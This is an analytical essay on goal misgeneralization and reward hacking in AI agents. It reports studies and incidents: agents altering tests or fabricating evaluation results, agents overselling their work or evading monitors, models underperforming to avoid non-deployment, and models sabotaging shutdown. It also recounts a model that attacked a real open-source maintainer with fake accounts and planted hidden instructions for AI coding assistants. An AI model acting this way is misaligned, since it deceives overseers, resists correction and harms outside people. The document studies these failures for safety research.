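
In Monster Gridworld, another of their examples, a longer game is enough to reveal that the agent learned the wrong goal. The agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, both monster and shield disappear. The agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were usually still around and a shield was nearly always worth having. In 200-step test games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, when it should have concentrated on apples. It treated shields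 as worth having in themselves, though they had been useful only as protection.

Continued training does not necessarily prevent this kind of failure. In another DeepMind experiment, an agent that never stopped learning was placed in a simulated world where it chopped trees. It learned to chop as fast as possible and nearly wiped out the trees before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent recovered because the trees eventually grew back, which it could not have done if their loss had been permanent.

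### "What's 6?"

In one DeepMind experiment, researchers gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before it answered. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

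This is goal misgeneralization by the DeepMind definition. Gopher could do the arithmetic, and the intended task was to work out the value without asking unnecessary questions, but it behaved as if the task were to ask at least one question before answering. The "training" consisted only of examples in a prompt, so the case also shows that the definition covers more than training by reward.

It is still hard to see this as pursuit of a goal. The commenter who objected to the other examples found it awkward to credit language models with goals at all, and attributed Gopher's question to faulty pattern-matching. Knowing a system's goal should also let us predict what it does when something gets in the way. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Gopher would have looked for another way to ask a question if the user had refused to answer. Always asking first is a habit it picked up from ten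 examples, none of which showed what to do without an unknown.

The CoinRun agent does much better on this kind of test because it jumps over whatever stands between it and the right-hand side. The question "What's 6?" is best described as an error in applying an ambiguous pattern. This suggests that the DeepMind definition alone is too broad to identify competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and that Langosco's comparison of agents with devices includes something the definition omits.

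### Soares's objection to the name

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the term "misgeneralization". He imagines two AI systems that seem to want to make people happy during training. They tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles. One does care about happiness, but its idea of it differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It has a mixture of desires, such as for energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behavior in training, and later it mostly pursues those.

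Soares thinks the term "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, especially the one with mixed desires. Primates had never been trying to maximize genetic fitness, so they were not misapplying a concept of it when they became clever enough to invent condoms.

The word matters to Soares because if the problem sounds like a misunderstanding, people may conclude that a smarter system will not have it. He agrees that a very capable AI would know that drugging everyone is not what people mean by happiness, but the difficulty is making it care. In effect, he worries that people will mistake a wrong goal for a capability failure and wait for progress to solve it.

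Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that "generalization" can simply mean how a system behaves in situations that differ from those it was trained in, whatever happens inside it. He said the "mis" expresses the programmer's judgment, as when she says that her software did the wrong thing. A commenter answered that "misgeneralization" still suggests a single correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" without much enthusiasm.

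The member of Langosco's team who had criticized the team's own definition argued that if drugging people earns a high score under the training reward, then the system with the odd idea of happiness is an example of reward misspecification, and only the one with mixed desires shows goal misgeneralization. Another commenter argued that what misgeneralizes is the goal an observer ascribes to the system to predict its behavior, which need not match anything inside the system.

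These replies make the term defensible, because neither formal definition refers to concepts. But Soares's worry about complacency remains, since someone who hears only the name could easily think it means a kind of mistake.

Experiments lend some support to his picture of mixed desires. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain why they chose one over another.

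Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' preferences among objects were more consistent than their training required. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. To test the agents' preferences, the researchers placed them in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one they reached first. They then gave every object a single score for each agent. On choices held back from the scoring, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object about 90% of the time.

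However, the agents' preferences did not match the training goal exactly, because they valued features such as shape and color to different degrees, and shape usually counted for more. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, color counted for more. An agent that had learned to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more seems to depend on details that nobody intended as instructions.

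Brown and Young also found that agents still valued features they had learned to value in the first stage of training after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. If a feature appeared in both goals, the agents learned to value it more and learned less about the new features. These were small networks in toy mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training, some of which developers use to shape the model's values.

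### Always choosing A

The 2022 demonstrations used game-playing agents and a language model that is now very old. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) provides a close counterpart of CoinRun for newer language models. The researchers turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions and used rewards to train models on 1,266 of them. For some models the right answer was always option A, and for others its position varied. Every answer that earned the correctness reward was correct. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the right answer in random positions.

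Many of the models had learned to choose A. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the problems right, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve. The same model got about 67% right after training with varied answer positions. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone does not prevent the problem, since Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell to 31% accuracy.

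Low accuracy could mean that training had destroyed the models' ability to do math, so the researchers compared each model's written reasoning with its final choice. On 29% of test problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out the right number but still chose a wrong option. For a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figure was 19%, or 66% when a second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The two measures differ too much to treat either number as exact, but both were much higher than after ordinary training.

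The models' training may have encouraged this split. In the early stages, they gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning. They reasoned before answering only in the last stage, and by then they had practiced choosing A without reasoning first.

The habit sometimes spread to other subjects. On 50 exam questions about topics such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was A and never when it was B. This was a single question, but swapping the options showed that the model was responding to their position, not their content. Another 200 training steps with varied positions removed the habit from some models, while others kept choosing A on the exam questions.

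This is strong evidence that a model can keep a skill without using it, as the first two conditions of the DeepMind definition require, but weaker evidence that the model has a goal. Always choosing A takes no skill and involves no obstacles, so in Langosco's terms the model looks more like a device than an agent.

A subtler version of the same ambiguity involves the grader. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The model might learn to recognize correct code or to predict what the human engineer would say. Both give the same answers throughout training but differ later on code designed to fool the engineer. The paper proves that a model may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking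 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the coin agent as a precedent for models that pursue whatever their grader rewards.

### When the wrong behavior is merely correlated with success

A system can learn an unwanted behavior even when that behavior scores worse than the intended one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems along with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not the model agreed with the hint. In separate runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

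Soubki and colleagues explain this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that an observer can read off the model's answers, it takes a simple form:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov, the covariance, is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint. These are right more often, so a training step makes each of them 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. Following the hint becomes more common because it accompanies correct answers, even though it is not itself rewarded.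 In the experiments, estimates from the equation closely tracked the measured change.

These models probably were not pursuing a wrong goal in the full sense. They had only half a billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter, without working anything out. If they could not reliably calculate (36 + 22) × 6 under those conditions, following a hint that was right half the time may have been the best they could do. The result shows how training can strengthen behavior that nobody rewarded, but it does not show that the models had a better method available.

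In all these experiments, something changed between training and testing, but in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) the tasks stayed the same. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and a prompt that urged it to pass the tests at any cost. It cheated 28% of the time by writing special code for particular tests. The researchers discarded every cheating solution, removed the urging from the prompt, and trained the model on the honest solutions. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before this training.

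This probably happened because the honest solutions came with reasoning that focused on the tests. Half of these explanations mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training on correct results also reinforced this way of thinking. But GPT-4.1, which cheated often before training, cheated less after the same training, though still more than after training that kept the original prompt.

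The researchers do not count this as goal misgeneralization, because the training problems did not leave open what to do on the test problems. They also think it is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. Those models, they think, more likely cheat because training rewarded similar cheating.

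## How coding agents learn to cheat, and how often they do

Reward hacking earns a high score, unlike the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin, so more training with the same scorer makes the hacking more common.

### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose developers train the billing agent on 1,000 attempts at difficult repairs. In 950 of them it works honestly, and the tests pass 10% of the time. In the other 50 it alters the tests, and they pass 90% of the time. The scorer checks only whether the tests pass, so it counts 95 successes from honest work and 45 from altered tests. Altering the tests therefore makes up 5% of the attempts but about 32% of the 140 successes that training strengthens.

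In one simple training method, developers have the model imitate its own successful attempts, then collect new attempts and repeat. Suppose each round of 1,000 attempts has the same mix as the previous round's successes, and neither success rate changes.

| Round | Attempts that alter the tests | Attempts that pass | Programs actually repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 140 | 95 |
| 2 | 321 | 357 | 68 |
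| 3 | 810 | 748 | 19 |
| 4 | 975 | 880 | 3 |

By the fourth round, the pass rate has risen from 14% to 88%, while the number of repaired programs has fallen from 95 to 3. Developers who watched only the pass rate would think the training was going well.

The general rule is short. If a share *p* of attempts takes the shortcut, the shortcut succeeds at rate *s*, and honest work succeeds at rate *h*, then the shortcut's share in the next round is

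*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *h*)

Each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by *s*/*h*, which is nine in this example. Real training changes a model in much smaller steps and usually improves its honest work too, so shortcuts would replace honest attempts more slowly and might never replace them completely. The ratio would still rise as long as the shortcut succeeds more often.

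The rule also implies that cheating should spread mainly on tasks the model finds hard. If honest repairs succeeded 80% of the time, one round would raise the shortcut's share only from 5% to 5.6%. Cheating on a task the model lacks the skill to do is partly a capability failure. It becomes a clear case of competent pursuit of a wrong goal when the model also cheats on tasks it could have done honestly.

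A scorer that catches some of the cheating may not stop training from rewarding it. If the scorer caught half of the altered tests and gave them no credit, the shortcut would still succeed 45% of the time, against 10% for honest work. It would have to catch eight in nine to remove the advantage. Training would also favor the kinds of cheating that are hardest to catch, because those would still earn credit.

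Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the model tries it at least occasionally. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that accompanied high reward spread when some of the available actions displayed it, but could not change when none did. A weak model that never tries to alter its tests therefore can't learn to do so in this way. Developers can't count on this with current models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about software and its weaknesses.

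A comparison of two related models gives some evidence that training by reward has this effect in practice. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a design and the same initial training on predicting text. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to training by reward. On the same tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and R1-Zero cheated more in all four task families. The comparison can't single out reward as the cause, though, because all of the models' later training differed.

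### What was known in 2025

In June 2025 METR reported on cheating by OpenAI's o3 model in two sets of tasks. The model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. The most likely reason for the gap is that in the research problems the model could read the code that calculated its score. The report showed that a leading model cheated without anyone asking it to, and that the same model's cheating rate could vary more than fortyfold between sets of tasks.

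Later that year Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, which removes most of the doubt about what counts as cheating. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

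That number comes from tasks that offered no honest way to pass, which corresponds to setting *h* to zero in the formula above. It therefore doesn't estimate the share of ordinary jobs on which GPT-5 would cheat. Thaman describes *ImpossibleBench* as measuring whether a model can fabricate a solution, whereas a test with an honest route shows whether the model will cheat when it doesn't need to.

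### Four measurements from 2026

Every task in Thaman's benchmark can be completed without cheating. The tasks imitate office work with data and software, such as finding the relevant entries in a large log or training and checking a small prediction model. Some stand alone, and others form chains of up to seven in which each task depends on the results of the one before. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. The test software records every command the agent runs and every file it opens, and a fixed set of rules flags cheating regardless of whether the final answer is right.

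The cheating rate across 13 models ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The flags seem reliable, since Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that 47 were flagged correctly, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no cheating. The samples are small, with 40 separate tasks and 35 chains per model, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale, but often that rationale presented the shortcut as sensible problem-solving rather than as cheating. In one episode, R1-Zero invented the results of an evaluation it had never run, and its reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

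Simple safeguards in the test environment, such as restricting which files the agent could open, reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still solved just as many tasks, so the cheating had not been making up for a lack of skill on most tasks. On harder versions of the tasks, however, models that had almost never cheated did so more often, as the formula would predict.

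Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, made cheating even easier to detect by planting an opportunity for it. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work, added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and used software to record whether the agent opened those files. They ran five models under five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to an explicit order not to read the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

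| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
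| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list every loophole in advance. A general request not to cheat roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often with the request than without it, and it still opened the folder in about one run in six when directly ordered not to.

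The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reprint only explains what the files are for. An agent could reasonably conclude from that notice that the files were there to help. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 opened the tests, told the user in its final report that it had done so, and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack, but it looks more like a misunderstanding that the agent cleared up itself. Explicit orders are harder to misread innocently, although some models still did so. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files did not forbid using them.

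Agents cheated more on harder tasks in this benchmark too, but they did not wait for honest work to fail first. In half of the general-request runs that involved a hack, the first hack came within the first quarter of the run. Agents usually look through their files at the start, so the early timing may partly reflect when they found the folder.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure something broader. Each of their 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole program from a written description, from a small data-reading tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating system's core of about 110,000. The agent can see and repeatedly run one set of tests, which check the program's features one at a time. A second, hidden set checks whether the same features work in combination. The measure of reward hacking is

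gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

For a database program, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, while a hidden test checks them together. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so Zhao and colleagues attribute any gap between visible and hidden test results to the agent gaming the visible tests.

Every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. The gap also grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

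A gap like this can arise without cheating. An agent that honestly builds each feature but can't make them work together will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Inability would also explain the two main patterns in the results, since weaker models had larger gaps and large programs are harder to get working as a whole. Zhao and colleagues did find at least one unmistakable cheat, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorized the test inputs. But the average gap combines cheating and capability failures in unknown proportions, so it is safer to treat it as a measure of how much the visible test results overstate the quality of the work.

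*SpecBench* also shows that selection can favor shortcuts without training. Zhao and colleagues placed each coding agent inside a program that requests many versions of the code and decides which to develop further. For OpenAI's agent Codex, always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap. Giving agents more steps did not close the gaps, and the worst gaps often grew.

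The widest spread in cheating rates between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Four models with publicly available parameters ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

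The scenarios cover 11 environments, and small differences between models mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the uncertainty range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but it may depend on the choice of scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The company pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

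As Faisal explains it, Gray Swan's broad definition of reward hacking covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. If the agent knew the file was in use, it sacrificed the other team's work to finish its task, but if it had not checked, it made a careless error much like the broken refunds in the billing example.

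### Why the rates can't be compared

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two older benchmarks, *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). *EvilGenie* consists of programming problems in an environment where cheating is easy, and uses hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files to detect it. All four models cheated on at least 78% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. The results for one of them, Claude Opus 5, are below, along with Gray Swan's result for the same model.

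| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate for Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 78% or more |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, no warning | Opening the planted solution or tests | 30.7% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, general request not to cheat | Opening the planted solution or tests | 17.4% |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, defeating the task's purpose or crossing a boundary | 14.1% |
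| *EvilGenie* | Gaming or editing the tests | 2% or less |

These figures come from the same model, so the differences must be due to the tests. An agent given an impossible task must either cheat or fail, while one given a solvable programming problem may simply solve it. A visible folder of answers is also easier to exploit than a flaw the agent must discover. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and least on *ImpossibleBench*. Because the models' order changes between tests, adjusting for difficulty can't put the results on one scale.

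Studies also differ in how they detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that adding hidden tests helped little. *SpecBench* relies on hidden tests alone. Roth and colleagues use software that records without error whether an agent opened a planted file, but it misses every other kind of cheating, so they call their rates a lower bound.

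The wording of instructions can matter as much as any of this. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The instructions described this as a test of the model's own ability. The model had access to a chess program and used it in all 20 games without mentioning it afterwards. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out through its own thinking. In five further games, the model never used the program, and it lost. Five games is a small sample, but a fall from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is hard to attribute to chance. A model trained to use tools may well have counted them among its abilities, although that doesn't explain why it didn't mention using one.

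Such doubts don't matter much to the people who run a benchmark. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that a loophole spoils a measurement whenever the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. A loophole can also put models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage. Going by the evaluator's intent is a sensible way to decide whether a score is valid, but it means that a cheating rate can include runs in which the agent did not know that anyone would object. Those runs are capability failures on the definition used here.

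Cheating can inflate scores considerably. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, ran models on a version of SWE-bench under the standard setup and a stricter one meant to block access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% under the standard setup to 82.0% under the stricter one. On a harder version of the benchmark, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap between the two setups of any model. That result is fairly credible because Cursor had nothing to gain from finding it.

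Tests also give conflicting results about whether cheating is getting worse. Cursor found much more reward hacking in newer models than in older ones, except among OpenAI's models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that several sources describe agents using longer and more complicated exploits. In Gray Swan's test, however, some newer models cheated much less than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and every Gemini 4 model Faisal mentions cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce the kinds of cheating this test covers, but the results don't show whether they have also reduced kinds that nobody has tested for.

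### Cheating on real work

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Zhang (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* by studying about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest came from work at Transluce, the research group where Zhang works.

Zhang looked for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens checks or reviews of its work without the user's permission. A language model judged each session against written criteria and counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences such as damage that was hard to reverse.

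Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The figure of about 2% for each behavior in the study's summary covers only the public sessions, and pooling all the sessions would give about 1%. The difference between the two sources suggests that the rates depend a lot on who is using the agents and for what. Zhang warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different set of tasks.

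These behaviors overlap with reward hacking but differ from it because most real sessions have no scorer, only a user whom the agent can satisfy or mislead. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new system. It could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test and then reported that the tests were converted. This began as a small capability failure that the user could have dealt with easily if the agent had disclosed it, but the false report made it worse by hiding it.

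Even a rate of 1% or 2% would mean a great many cases, given how much software these agents write. The true rate may be higher, since Zhang designed the criteria to avoid labeling harmless sessions as severe, and criteria that cautious tend to miss some real cases.

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior, gives more detail on what agents do in the serious cases. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do and are the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's safety reports on its models, and METR believes that most of these incidents happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. The number of incidents from each company mostly reflects how much it publishes, and a developer that disclosed nothing would not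 appear in the public part of the list.

In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely at the work. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is to be expected, because the list includes only incidents that somebody caught. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones.

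Cheating on a benchmark usually harms only the people who rely on the score. But Zhang and Faisal both report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Whether such behavior grows out of the same habit as altering a test is a separate question from how often agents cheat.

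## How to tell an error from a wrong goal

An agent that breaks into an outside company's systems during a test may be cheating, or it may have mistaken the company for part of the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, offers two conditions for deciding such cases. By these conditions, a model that gives its user something unwanted is misaligned if it could have produced what the user preferred and could tell which output the user wanted. A model that lacked the ability is merely incompetent. The second condition serves much the same purpose as "knowingly" in Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment.

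Codex had learned to continue code as its training examples would, and code with mistakes is most likely to be followed by more code with mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore gave it prompts with subtle bugs. Codex then wrote worse code than it could, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap between its actual and possible performance grew with model size.

Some of that growth may be arithmetic. If bugs in the prompt halve every model's success rate, a model that solves 10% of problems loses 5 points and one that solves 30% loses 15. The experiment rules out lack of skill, since the same models did better without the bugs. It is less clear that Codex could tell what the user wanted, because a model trained only to continue text may not treat "write correct code" as a request. The result also doesn't show that Codex was pursuing a different goal. It was imitating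 its prompt, and a model can meet both conditions without pursuing any goal.

### Bringing out the missing skill

The usual way to check whether a model can do a task is elicitation, which uses prompting or light training to bring out abilities the model already has. If a different prompt gets the right answer, the model's earlier failure was not due to a lack of skill.

It is difficult to decide how hard researchers may try to bring out a skill when they test whether a model has it. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems when it had one attempt at each, but 70.2% when it had 100. On one problem that Chen and colleagues print, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing, so 100 attempts would produce at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. It would be odd to conclude that Codex was withholding an answer that it finds once in 200 tries.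 Training raises a similar problem, because the more examples researchers need to bring out a skill, the more likely it is that the examples taught the model that skill.

Failing to elicit an ability is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. The researchers may have chosen a poor prompt, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites experiments in which some models did worse on a test when a high score would have made developers less likely to deploy them.

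### Giving clearer instructions

If a model misunderstood what its user wanted, a clearer instruction should change its behavior. This test weakened the interpretation that models were trying to preserve themselves in some well-known experiments by Palisade Research, which studies risky behavior in AI systems. Palisade gave models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

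In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reexamined one of these experiments in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. A model whose goal was to survive would have had little reason to comply just because the instructions were clearer.

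Ambiguity doesn't explain all of Palisade's results, however. The group's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes tests with increasingly explicit prompts. One fairly clear prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strongest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Surprisingly, the models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

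A change in behavior after a clearer instruction can also be misleading. The model may have misunderstood the earlier instruction, or it may have understood and complied only when the order was firmer. An employee who stops taking office supplies home after an explicit ban may have known all along that the company would object. If the behavior continues, the model may have lost the instruction, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did.

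### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, dealt with a more serious case in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

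In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which tries to reach a target through software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

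The attack was clearly competent. The code-hosting site GitHub suspended the model's first two accounts because they used disposable email addresses, so the model found another way to register and got a third account working. But we can't tell from this persistence whether the model knew it was attacking a real person. It referred to the people involved as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it really believed this, the attack resulted from a factual error.

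The conditions of the test make an innocent explanation more plausible. AISI's explanation, as reported by Cyber Daily, was that a configuration mistake had left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. But Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reported that in some instances an agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for the intended one. The two accounts may describe different runs.

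AISI had not told the model that everything was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after evaluators had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Those models had much better reason to believe, wrongly, that the systems were simulated.

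*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false belief explained the attack on the maintainer. Like Yue's email agent, Mythos 5 had worked from compaction summaries of its earlier history. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, and that the attack would affect real people. When the model resumed work, another AI system simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

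If the false belief had caused the attack, these clarifications should have stopped it. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued in 25 of 25 runs. The researchers then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" and an instruction to undo what the model had already done. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The fall from 25 runs to 3 matters as much as the 3 that remained, because it shows that a direct order usually stopped the model when information about the harm had not. This is hard to explain as a simple mistake about who was real. However, Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparation for an attack as continuing it, and the model was reading contradictory notes, since the edited summary still listed the malicious code change among its next steps. They also point out that limits on a task would normally come from the developer or user, not from a summary.

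### Asking the model separately

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the attack at the same point in the task. Once about four clarifications were in place, it answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task with the same information, it attacked. In those replays, it apparently met the condition of being able to tell what the user wanted.

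Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

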